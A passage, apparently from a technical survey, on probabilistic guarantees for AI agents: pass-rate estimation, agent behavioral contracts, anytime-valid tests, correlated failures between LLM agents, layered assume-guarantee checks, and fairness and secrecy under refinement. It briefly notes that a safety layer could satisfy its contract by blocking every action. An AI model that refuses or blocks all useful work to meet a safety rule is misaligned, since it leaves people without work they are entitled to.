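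The Thinkingbox figures for passing every time are probably somewhat high, because they come from raising each task's observed pass rate to the power of 20, a method that Milletarì and Kundu show is biased upwards. A task that passes 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.36 of a success, even though one run failed. An unbiased estimate of the chance of passing k runs in a row, given c successes in n runs, is C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is zero for this task because k is 20 and c is 19.

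The gap can be large even for a model that nearly always succeeds within a few attempts. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% on engineering simulations and a pass^3 of 77.1%. Retries help if the user can recognise a correct result and discard the others, but a shop can't easily take back a refund it has already paid.

A few runs give only weak evidence about one task, even if the policy passes them all. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%.

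Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and measured consistency separately from accuracy. If a task's pass rate is p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that passes four times out of five scores only 0.36, while one that fails every time gets a perfect score. Consistency was low for every model, although the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could.

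Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its average pass rate on Thinkingbox rose by about nine percentage points, but its pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds, hardly changed. This suggests that the model mainly became more reliable at tasks it could already do.

### Contracts that allow recovery

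In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposed a contract that tolerates some lapses. An agent must never break a hard constraint, such as "never refund more than the price", but it may break a soft one, such as a rule about tone, if it recovers soon enough.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the full definition. Let c(t) be the share of soft constraints that the agent satisfies at step t. The agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, given that the precondition holds at the start, each of these statements has a probability of at least p:

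- Every hard constraint holds at every step.
- Whenever c(t) is below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

Suppose the shop has five soft constraints, δ is 0.2 and k is 2. A session in which c takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 is acceptable, because c falls below 0.8 at step 3 and recovers at step 5. With k = 1, the session would fail. Nothing limits how often the agent may lapse, so with k = 2 it could break every soft constraint in two steps out of every three and still comply.

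The numbers δ and k only weaken the postcondition. If the state includes a log of the session, "every lapse ended within k steps" is either true or false of each final state, so it is an ordinary postcondition. Raising δ or k makes more sessions acceptable, so a contract with smaller values refines one with larger values.

With p = 0.95, an agent may break hard constraints in 5% of sessions, and the contract doesn't limit the damage. The two statements also have separate probabilities, so the agent may satisfy both in as few as 90% of sessions. If these probabilities held for every starting state, the contract would work like S2 0.98⊕ abort, and the laws of pGCL would apply. But the definition only requires the precondition to hold, so p can be an average over starting states. In that case, p is only an overall pass rate, subject to the subgroup bound.

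Bhardwaj tested seven models in 1,980 sessions. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and the recovery success rate ranged from 17% to 100%. These are observed rates, so a developer who wants to claim a particular p still needs a confidence bound.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the developer chooses the number of runs in advance. A network that fails 0.2% of the time has only a 0.25% chance of passing 3,000 runs in a row. But if the developer restarts the count after every failure, the network will eventually pass 3,000 in a row, after about 200,000 runs on average. The developer may then wrongly report a failure rate below 0.1%.

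*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* avoids this problem with a method based on betting. To show that the success rate is above p₀, the developer starts with an imaginary €1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 up to but not including 1/p₀. The developer can issue a certificate as soon as the money reaches 1/α, which is €20 for α = 0.05.

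If the true success rate is p₀ or lower, each bet breaks even or loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching €20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds throughout the test, so the developer can check the total after each run and stop at any point.

For p₀ = 0.98, the choice of bet has these effects:

| Bet λ | Runs needed with no failures | Extra passes needed after each failure |
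|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 302 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 120 |
| 1 | 152 | 198 |

A fixed test would need 149 runs without a failure, so being able to stop at any time can require as few as three extra runs. A larger bet finishes sooner if no run fails but loses more when one does. In a simulation of 8,000 sequences with a success rate equal to p₀, at most 4.7% received a false certificate at any of the six bet sizes tested.

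The method tests the hypothesis that the chance of success on the next run, given all earlier results, never exceeds p₀, so the runs don't need to be independent. This hypothesis is stricter than one about the average. For example, a policy might always pass or always fail, depending on one fair coin flip before the test. Its average success rate is 50%, which doesn't exceed p₀ = 0.5. But with λ = 1, eight passes turn €1 into more than €25, so the policy gets a certificate half the time.

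A certificate describes only what happened during the test. In one trial of the software, a certificate was followed by 340 consecutive failures and correctly stayed valid, because later failures don't change the evidence that the chance of success had been above p₀ at some earlier point. An anytime-valid test therefore can't bound future demonic choices either, and a shop that relies on such a test has to keep monitoring its refunds.

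### Combining proofs and tests

A developer can save runs by proving part of the specification and testing the rest. Suppose a verifier proves S2 for 90% of the shop's returns, and the policy passes 3,000 independent runs on the other 10%. The failure rate in the tested part is then below 0.1%, so the overall rate is below 0.01%. Testing alone would have needed about 30,000 runs for the same bound.

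*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that does this for physical systems with learned components. The developer can support each component's assume-guarantee contract with a proof, simulated tests or an assumption. A proof counts as a probability of 1, tests give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, and an assumption gives whatever probability the developer states. ScenicProver fixes the number of tests in advance to avoid optional stopping.

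The tool then combines the evidence. If a contract holds with probability at least p, so does every weaker contract that it refines. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are correlated. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the evidence for each contract to be independent.

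The first case study is an automatic braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The system estimates this distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate in clear air, but the camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both within a certain error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

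After eight hours of testing, ScenicProver guaranteed a safe distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. Both bounds hold with 99.8% confidence. Testing combined with the sensor guarantees did better in 15 minutes than testing alone did in eight hours.

The second case study is a drone flying along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of scenes. At 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed probability of success after eight hours was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. The bound on the failure rate therefore fell by about half, roughly in line with the share of scenes that no longer needed tests. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The theorem prover Lean checked both sets, so their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them.

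Both results rely on assumptions about the equipment. The sensor guarantees stand in for manufacturers' specifications, and the braking study assumes that full braking slows the car as expected with probability at least 99%. The results also apply only to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

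## Combining learned components

Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with a chain of models. One extracts the price and purchase date from the customer's email, another calculates the refund, and a third writes the reply. By monotonicity, a developer should be able to replace any of these models with a refinement without rechecking the others. This still works when the models' outputs are random, as long as the developer compares the old and new models over every post-expectation and not just by their pass rates.

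### Replacing one component

Let S′ refine S and T′ refine T. For a sequence and any post-expectation X,

wp(S; T, X) = wp(S, wp(T, X))

≤ wp(S, wp(T′, X))

≤ wp(S′, wp(T′, X)) = wp(S′; T′, X)

The first inequality holds because T′ guarantees at least as high an average as T from every state, and raising a post-expectation never lowers the average that S guarantees. The second follows from the definition of S ⊑ S′, with wp(T′, X) as the post-expectation.

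Pass rates are not enough for that second step. Even if X is always 0 or 1, wp(T′, X) is a probability and can be any number in between, so S′ has to match S on fractional post-expectations too. McIver and Morgan explain this with a board game in which the player keeps whatever money lies on the final square. If a second game follows, the average winnings from each of its starting squares become the money on the final squares of the first game. Even if each final square of the second game holds either £1 or nothing, a final square of the first may therefore have to hold 50p.

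For a choice between cases,

wp(if G then S else T, X) = [G] × wp(S, X) + [¬G] × wp(T, X)

In any state one branch has weight 1 and the other has weight 0, so refining a branch can't lower the result. For a loop, McIver and Morgan take the limit of a series of shortened loops. The first allows no passes, the next allows one, the next two, and so on, and any run that needs more passes counts as worth zero. Each shortened loop contains only sequences and cases, so refining the loop's body can't lower any of them or their limit.

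### Equal pass rates, different results

Let s be the number of details, out of the price and the date, that the first model reads correctly. The shop can choose between two models for this job:

Early = (s := 1) ⊓ (s := 0 ½⊕ s := 2)

Late = (s := 0 ⊓ s := 1) ½⊕ (s := 1 ⊓ s := 2)

Early and Late each read two details. Early either reads exactly one correctly or flips a fair coin to decide between getting neither right and getting both right, and nobody knows which it will do. Late always flips the coin. It reads none or one correctly if the coin lands heads, and one or two if it lands tails, but nobody knows which number it will be in either case.

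Any true-or-false test of s amounts to a set of acceptable values. The two models guarantee the same probability for every set:

| Acceptable values of s | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0, only 1 or only 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

For "1 or 2", Early guarantees min(1, 1/2) = 1/2. Late guarantees 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1, which is also 1/2.

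Now let the next model calculate the right refund with probability s/2. It always succeeds with both details, succeeds half the time with one, and never succeeds with none. The guaranteed probability of a correct refund is then

Early: min(1/2, 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

Late: 1/2 × min(0, 1/2) + 1/2 × min(1/2, 1) = 1/4

Early refines Late, so the shop can safely replace Late with Early. Replacing Early with Late halves the guarantee, although the table shows no difference between them.

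A benchmark score contains far less information than that table. It covers one set of acceptable outputs instead of all of them, averages over many inputs, and reflects only the conditions at the time of the test. Two models can therefore have the same score but behave differently, even when no demonic choice is involved. Suppose a shop replaces one model with another, and each reads the price correctly in 90% of emails. When the old model fails, it leaves the price blank and the next model asks the customer. When the new one fails, it fills in a plausible wrong price, so the shop pays the wrong refund for one email in ten.

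To replace a model in a chain safely, the developer needs a specification of what the next model relies on. If the replacement refines that specification, nobody has to recheck the rest of the chain. But if the developer tuned the next model on the old model's outputs, it may rely on patterns in those outputs that no specification mentions. The developer then has to retest the replacement and the next model together.

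### When the unknown choice happens

The demonic choice comes before the coin flip in Early and after it in Late, so it can depend on the result only in Late. McIver and Morgan's example of two coins that should match isolates this effect, and it also works for a biased coin. Let the flipped coin c1 land on heads with probability p, and let the demonic choice set c2.

If the demon moves second, the rule for demonic choice gives

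wp(c2 := heads ⊓ c2 := tails, [c1 = c2]) = min([c1 = heads], [c1 = tails]) = 0

because c1 can't show both faces. The guarantee is therefore zero for every p, as it was for a fair coin.

If the demon moves first, the flip comes last in the program and the calculation starts with it:

wp(c1 := heads p⊕ c1 := tails, [c1 = c2]) = p × [c2 = heads] + (1 − p) × [c2 = tails]

The demon can then only pick the face that c1 is less likely to show, so the guaranteed probability of a match is min(p, 1 − p), or 0.3 for p = 0.7. Changing the goal to a mismatch gives the same two answers, because the demon adapts its choice to the goal.

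A customer who reads the assistant's first reply before writing the next message is a demon that moves second. Testing the assistant with a fixed script of customer messages measures its performance against a demon that moves first. The results may be much better than the shop can guarantee in a real conversation, particularly with a customer trying to get an excessive refund.

### Learned guards

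The case law lets a program choose a branch according to a condition G. In a chain of models, a classifier often makes that choice. McIver and Morgan define "if G then S else T" as a probabilistic choice, S [G]⊕ T, which runs S with probability 1 if G is true and 0 if it is false. If a classifier outputs yes for the current input with probability g, which can be anything between 0 and 1, the program becomes S g⊕ T.

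The law requires at least one guard to be true, which is trivial here because the classifier always returns yes or no. The difficulty is in the branches, because a branch S can no longer assume its guard G, as it can in ordinary code. S can assume only that the classifier returned yes, so it may receive inputs for which G is false.

Suppose the shop refunds v for damaged items and v − 5 for the rest, and a classifier reads the email to decide which applies. S2 allows both amounts, so the program refines S2 however often the classifier is wrong. If the specification instead requires v for damaged items and v − 5 for others, every mistake violates it. If the classifier is right about an email with probability 0.97, the refund is then acceptable with probability 0.97. If the branches are learned too, and the right branch gives an acceptable refund with probability 0.99 while the wrong one never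 does, the probability falls to about 0.96 (0.97 × 0.99).

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can violate a specification at different rates. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are fraudulent, and the shop sends flagged requests to staff and pays the rest automatically. One classifier misses 30 fraudulent requests and flags no honest ones, while another catches all the fraud but flags 30 honest requests. Both are 97% accurate. If the specification lets staff handle any request but forbids automatic payment of fraudulent ones, the first classifier causes a violation in 3% of requests and the second causes none. The developer therefore needs a separate error rate for each branch.

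### Loops of learned steps

An agent that works through a long task is a loop whose body is a learned component. Suppose that from every state satisfying the loop's invariant, one pass preserves the invariant with probability at least 0.999. If the invariant holds at the start, it still holds after n passes with probability at least 0.999ⁿ.

| Passes | Guarantee at 0.999 per pass | Failure rate per pass needed for 99% overall |
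|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In these figures, a single lapse fails the whole run, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better. The figures also hold only if the pass rate is 0.999 in every state. If 0.999 is only the average pass rate at each step, the success rate over 1,000 steps could be anything from zero to 99.9%. It is zero if every run contains exactly one failed step, and 99.9% if all the failures fall in the same run out of every 1,000. If the steps are independent, it is again about 37%.

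The loop must also finish. In ordinary code, the variant V has to fall on every pass. For a learned body, it is enough that V has at most N possible values and that each pass lowers it with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The chance that the next N passes would all lower V is then at least εᴺ, so the loop finishes with probability one. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state may fail this condition. If it returns to an earlier state and nothing else in the system has changed, it will repeat the same actions forever.

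### Multiplying pass rates

If one model reads 95% of emails correctly and the next calculates 98% of refunds correctly, it is tempting to multiply and expect 93% overall. The rules of pGCL show when this is justified. Suppose that S establishes mid with probability at least p from every state satisfying pre, and that T establishes post with probability at least q from every state satisfying mid. Then wp(T, [post]) is at least q × [mid], so for every starting state that satisfies pre,

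wp(S; T, [post]) ≥ wp(S, q × [mid]) = q × wp(S, [mid]) ≥ pq

The equality uses a property that McIver and Morgan call scaling. Multiplying a post-expectation by a constant multiplies the guaranteed average by the same constant. The result holds even if failures are not independent, because T succeeds with probability at least q from every acceptable state in which S can end.

A pass rate is an average over inputs and gives no such assurance. For pass rates, the developer needs the chain rule of probability. If Aᵢ is the event that stage i passes, then

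P(all pass) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

where P(A₂ | A₁) is the pass rate of stage 2 on the runs where stage 1 passed. This is always true, but the developer has to measure each stage on the outputs of the earlier ones. Those outputs can make a large difference. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the model Mistral Small failed 37% of its tasks when it took over from another copy of itself, and 6% when it took over from the stronger Grok 4.5.

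If the stages are independent, each conditional rate equals the ordinary pass rate, and the chain rule becomes the simple product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. If the developer knows nothing about how the failures are related, only limits remain. The probability that at least one stage fails can't exceed the sum of the failure rates, so

P(all pass) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − … − (1 − pₘ) = p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The stages also can't all pass more often than the weakest one does. These two limits are the Fréchet bounds. For four stages with the same pass rate they are:

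| Pass rate of each stage | Guaranteed floor | Product if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 32% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99% |

A chain of four stages that each succeed on 75% of tasks can fail on every task, because each stage may fail on a different quarter of them. If all the stages fail on the same quarter, the chain succeeds on 75% of tasks.

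For a chain of m stages, the floor is zero whenever the average pass rate is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 90% for ten stages. When the stages are very reliable, the floor is so close to the product of the pass rates that assuming independence barely raises the lower bound.

The same limit applies to separate clauses of one postcondition. In Dijkstra's calculus, a program that is certain to establish R and certain to establish R′ is certain to establish both, so a developer can prove the clauses one at a time. This doesn't hold for probabilities. McIver and Morgan give the example of a program that picks curtain A, B or C with equal probability. It avoids A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 2/3, but it avoids both only when it picks B, which has probability 1/3. That is the Fréchet floor, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, and it is below the product, 4/9. If the shop tests separately whether refunds are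 correct and whether replies are polite, it can't multiply the two results to get the probability of both.

### Shared failures

For two components with pass rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

where c, the covariance, is positive if the components tend to fail on the same inputs. The same c appears in both lines because P(both fail) equals 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both pass). A chain needs both components to pass, so shared failures raise its success rate above the product. A backup system fails only when both components fail, so shared failures make it worse than the product suggests.

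Suppose the shop has two models that each fail 2% of the time. In a chain, both succeed in 96.04% of cases if they fail independently and in 98% if they always fail together. If one model is instead a backup for the other, the shop is left without a good answer in 0.04% of cases if they fail independently and in 2% if they always fail together. The backup doesn't help in the second case because it fails whenever the first model does.

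*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj of Qualixar and two independent researchers, measured how often models fail together. The team registered its main hypotheses before collecting the data. Each of the 18,000 missions was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code graded both agents. The first agent was always Mistral Small. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a model from a different company (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each.

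| Second agent | Both failed | Expected if independent | Both passed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 36.3% | 14.6% | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.2% | 19.9% | 48.1% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 14.0% | 58.3% | 39.2% |

With two copies of Mistral Small, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90%) of those. If two backups failed in the same pattern, adding the second one would cut the shop's failure rate only from 39.4% to 36.3%.

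In a handoff, a mistake by the first agent may cause the second to fail, so the overlap in their failures doesn't have to come from shared weaknesses. The researchers therefore also tested agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still both failed in 83–85% of the missions where at least one failed. Passed-on mistakes can't explain that result, although they may have added to the overlap in the handoffs.

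Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association in every arrangement tested. Using a different company's model did not consistently improve the result further, but the experiment included only one substitute of each kind. Ministral 8B was also weaker than the model it replaced, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a less capable one.

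The paper advises developers not to multiply the reliabilities of components that share a model. This advice is right for backups. For the chain in this experiment, though, multiplying the two agents' pass rates would have given a cautious estimate of 38.1%, since both agents passed in 59.7% of missions. This holds only when both pass rates come from the same missions. A developer who takes the second agent's rate from an easier benchmark could still overestimate the chain's reliability.

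*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined far more models and used a different measure: how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, whereas the result for Ministral and Gemma was unclear. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even across different companies and architectures. Combining more accurate models may therefore provide less protection against the errors they still make.

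This also matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the grader's own. Similarly, the shop's reviewer model could approve a wrong refund because it would have made the same mistake.

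Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction. These correlations are therefore weaker evidence of shared flaws than two models choosing the same wrong answer.

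### A floor from partial records

A developer who can't assume independence doesn't have to settle for the Fréchet floor. Suppose three components each pass 60% of missions, for which the floor is zero, but records show that every pair passes together in 46.5% of missions. Within the 60% where component 1 passes, components 2 and 3 each pass in 46.5 percentage points, so they must overlap in at least

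46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points

All three therefore pass in at least 33% of missions.

The certificate in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* automates this kind of reasoning. Four components have 16 possible patterns of passes and failures. The software considers every way of dividing the probability among these patterns that is consistent with the measured rates, within Clopper–Pearson limits, and finds the lowest probability that all four components pass. This lower bound requires no assumption about how the components' failures are related, but the missions must be independent.

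In a test with four copies of one model and 717 missions, all four copies passed in 53% of missions. Using only the pass rates for single copies and pairs, the software guaranteed a joint pass rate of at least 25%, at 95% confidence. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this bound to 41%. The developer could have gotten a bound of about 50% by counting the missions where all four passed. The certificate is more useful when the records cover parts of a system but not the whole system. The number of pass/fail patterns doubles with each component, so the method can't handle a chain of 50.

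The researchers warn against filling the gap with a standard statistical model of dependence. In a simulation, they chose three components whose individual and pairwise pass rates fitted such a model perfectly. The model gave a 39% probability that all three would pass, but the true probability was 33%. With 250 missions, the model's supposed 95% lower bound was at or below the true probability in only 36% of trials. With 2,000 missions, that share fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

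### Contracts with probabilities

The sequence law requires the first component to establish the condition that the second one needs. Bhardwaj's original agent contracts use the same idea. As *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* explains, the first agent's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff, must imply the second agent's precondition. The method then multiplies the success rates of the agents and the handoff, which also assumes that, once the handoff is valid, the second agent's success does not depend on whether the first agent met its contract. This assumption would be unnecessary if the second agent's success rate held for every valid handoff, not just on average.

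In *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg use a model that makes this distinction. It assigns a separate probability distribution over outputs to each possible history of inputs. A contract states an assumption, a guarantee and a minimum probability for the guarantee. A system's specification might require that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours is below 0.05. The developer writes a contract for each component and must then show that the contracts together refine this specification.

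Hampus and Nyberg give an algorithm that settles this question in a finite number of steps. It works with conditions that a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, can check. For example, a motor must not overheat in its first 1,000 seconds or twice within any 1,000 seconds. The algorithm compares only specifications, so the developer still has to show that each component satisfies its contract. It also needs precise conditions, and none exist for whether a reply is helpful.

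In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose probabilistic contracts for language-model agents. They argue that an agent needs three separate layers of checks because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it.

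- Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules.
- Once the sensors have data, the operational layer checks whether conditions are within the range for which the robot has certification, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, the functional layer prevents collisions and limits the force of its arm.

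Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, as in the sequence law. With illustrative pass rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the probability that all three layers pass is at least 0.77 (the Fréchet lower bound), and it is 0.79 if they pass independently. If the user layer, which comes first, removes plans that would have caused failures later, the later layers may pass more often. For example, if their pass rates given that all earlier layers passed are 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.86.

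Another of the paper's formulas adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the Fréchet floor and wrongly presents the result as a lower bound. The result is an upper bound, because the formula overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, it gives 0.830, but the exact value under the same assumptions is 0.826. The chain-rule figure of 0.86 rests on different assumptions. Its conditional rate of 0.94 implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, whereas the other calculation assumes 2%.

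The claim that three layers are necessary is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require the layers to be separate components. Bensalem and colleagues argue that any design with fewer layers either leaves a property unchecked or contains the three stages inside a single component, so a single program that performs the three checks in order counts as a three-layer design. Their argument does show that some checks have to wait for information. They do give a practical reason to separate the layers, which is that outsiders can then audit each one and estimate its pass rate.

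Some researchers would prefer to train safe behaviour directly into the model. Bensalem and colleagues regard this as complementary to their proposal, but doubt that it can replace explicit contracts where certification is required. Others want yes-or-no guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues reply that random outputs and imperfect sensors make probabilities unavoidable for the whole system. The point about sensors is convincing, but randomness alone doesn't rule out certainty, since a sampled policy satisfies S2 if every refund it can produce is acceptable. They also accept that three checks may be too slow for fast control, so they limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan. A layer could meet its safety contract by blocking every action. They leave this problem open, though a specification can avoid it by requiring a useful result, as S2 does by requiring a refund.

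The layers' conditional pass rates limit how freely a developer can replace parts. The 0.94 for the operational layer is an average over the plans that the language model writes and the user layer accepts. A new language model may write different plans, which can change the average even if the operational layer's code stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a developer who updates the model has to estimate all the probabilities again. A layer's contract could instead give a minimum probability for every plan that satisfies its assumption. That contract would still hold after the update, and the developer would only have to recheck how often the new model's plans satisfy the assumption.

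## Properties that refinement does not preserve

A postcondition applies to one run at a time. The shop can tell that a €47 refund on a €50 item satisfies S2 without knowing what any other customer received. Equal treatment requires that two customers who return the same item after the same number of days get the same refund, so checking it means comparing refunds. Secrecy and consistency also depend on how runs compare. A program can therefore refine its specification exactly and still treat customers unequally or reveal their secrets.

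### Hyperproperties

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general definition of such requirements. They treat a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it can depend on all the runs together.

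Refinement does not preserve noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public sees. It also does not preserve a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Under such a limit, whether a slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose a program has a public bit, out, and a secret bit, secret. Its specification lets it set the public bit freely:

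out:[true, out = 0 ∨ out = 1]

Anyone who sees the result learns nothing about the secret, because both values of out are possible whatever the secret is. But the assignment law permits this step:

out:[true, out = 0 ∨ out = 1] ⊑ out := secret

The specification lets the developer choose the value of the public bit, and copying the secret is one of the permitted choices. Proving that the copy is a correct refinement only requires showing that the secret is 0 or 1, which is true of any bit. The finished program therefore refines the specification correctly but publishes the secret, even though the specification seems to promise that the two bits will be unrelated. Jeremy Jacob pointed out the problem in the late 1980s, and Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls it the refinement paradox.

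Changing the data representation can leak information in the same way. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) explains that a malicious developer can exploit cases where several concrete values represent one abstract value. For example, if a specification mentioned only whole euros, a program could encode a secret in the cents.

### Unequal refunds

S2 leaves a similar choice open. Suppose the shop's network also receives the customer's surname n, and computes

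if n starts with A–M → r := v ▯ n starts with N–Z → r := v − 5 fi

Ms Adams gets a €50 refund for a €50 item, and Ms Young gets €45 for an identical one on the same day. Both refunds satisfy S2. A verifier would prove that the network refines S2, and all 3,000 runs in a test would pass.

A developer had to write the code that leaked the secret bit, but no engineer chose to favour the first half of the alphabet here. S2 left the amount open, and training determined it from patterns in the data. If staff used to deduct €5 more often from customers with certain surnames, the network may have learned to do the same. A different training seed might have led to different amounts. A developer who writes r := v also makes a choice that S2 left open, but anyone can read that line and see that the surname does not affect r.

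The simplest precaution is to withhold the surname. If the network receives only v and d, and always gives the same output for the same input, equal orders get equal refunds and no verification is needed. This doesn't work for a language model that reads customers' emails, because most people sign them.

### Which comparisons survive refinement

"Equal orders get equal refunds" compares two runs. If no two permitted runs violate it, removing runs can't create a violation. Every refinement of a specification with this property therefore has it too, at least for the orders that the original precondition covers. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed, and refinement always preserves exactly these.

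The surname network does not break this rule, because S2 never had the property. S2 allows €50 for Ms Adams and €45 for Ms Young. S2 never had consistency either, since it allows a full refund on a €50 item and a €5 deduction on one that costs a cent more. Refinement lost nothing in these cases, because the shop's specification was already missing a requirement.

Refinement can cause a real loss of secrecy. Under S2, the amount of a refund reveals nothing about the customer's surname, because the same amounts are possible for every customer with the same order. One way to state this property is generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two runs, a third run combines the secret input of one with the public events of the other. If Ms Adams can get €50 and Ms Young can get €45 for the same order, then Ms Adams must also be able to get €45. S2 permits that run, but the surname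 network does not.

Refinement can also violate a requirement that outputs vary. A specification that accepts any 12-letter string as a new password permits a program that always returns "aaaaaaaaaaaa".

| Property | S2 | Surname network | r := v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund is within €5 of the price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal orders get equal refunds | No | No | Yes |
| Equal orders have the same set of possible refunds | Yes | No | Yes |
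| Every customer has more than one possible refund | Yes | No | No |

The property in the second row is subset-closed, so r := v can gain it, but no later refinement can lose it. The properties in the last two rows are not subset-closed.

In 1995 Bill Roscoe proposed a definition of security that avoids the paradox. A system is secure only if it looks deterministic to anyone without access to the secrets. Refinement preserves this property. However, the program that sets the public bit freely fails the definition even though it reveals nothing, so developers who adopt the definition must give up harmless variation in what the public sees.

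### Verifying two copies of a network

If the specification lacks a comparison, the developer can add one. The postcondition of N can't mention another run of N, but the postcondition of two copies can. Let N′ be N with every variable renamed, so that v becomes v′, and let pre be the precondition of S2. Equal treatment is then the claim

r, r′:[pre ∧ pre′ ∧ v = v′ ∧ d = d′, r = r′] ⊑ N; N′

The surnames n and n′ may differ. This construction, called self-composition, turns a comparison of two runs into an ordinary statement about one run of a larger program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough for any safety hyperproperty whose violations involve at most k runs.

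*CertiFair* (2022) joins two copies of a neural network into one larger network. The precondition relates the two inputs and the postcondition relates the two outputs, so a counterexample is a pair of customers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that noninterference and fairness checks of this kind are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This is the same complexity class as checking that a single network's output stays within an interval, which single-network verifiers already do.

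In practice, proving fairness is much harder than proving a property of a small region around one known input, because the proof has to cover pairs of inputs from the whole input space. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) tried α,β-CROWN on a merged pair of networks. It found counterexamples within seconds but was ineffective at proving fairness. Their own tool divides the input space into parts and calculates output bounds for two groups, such as men and women. If the bounds guarantee that both groups get the same yes-or-no answer throughout a part, the tool certifies that part. Otherwise it may split the part further.

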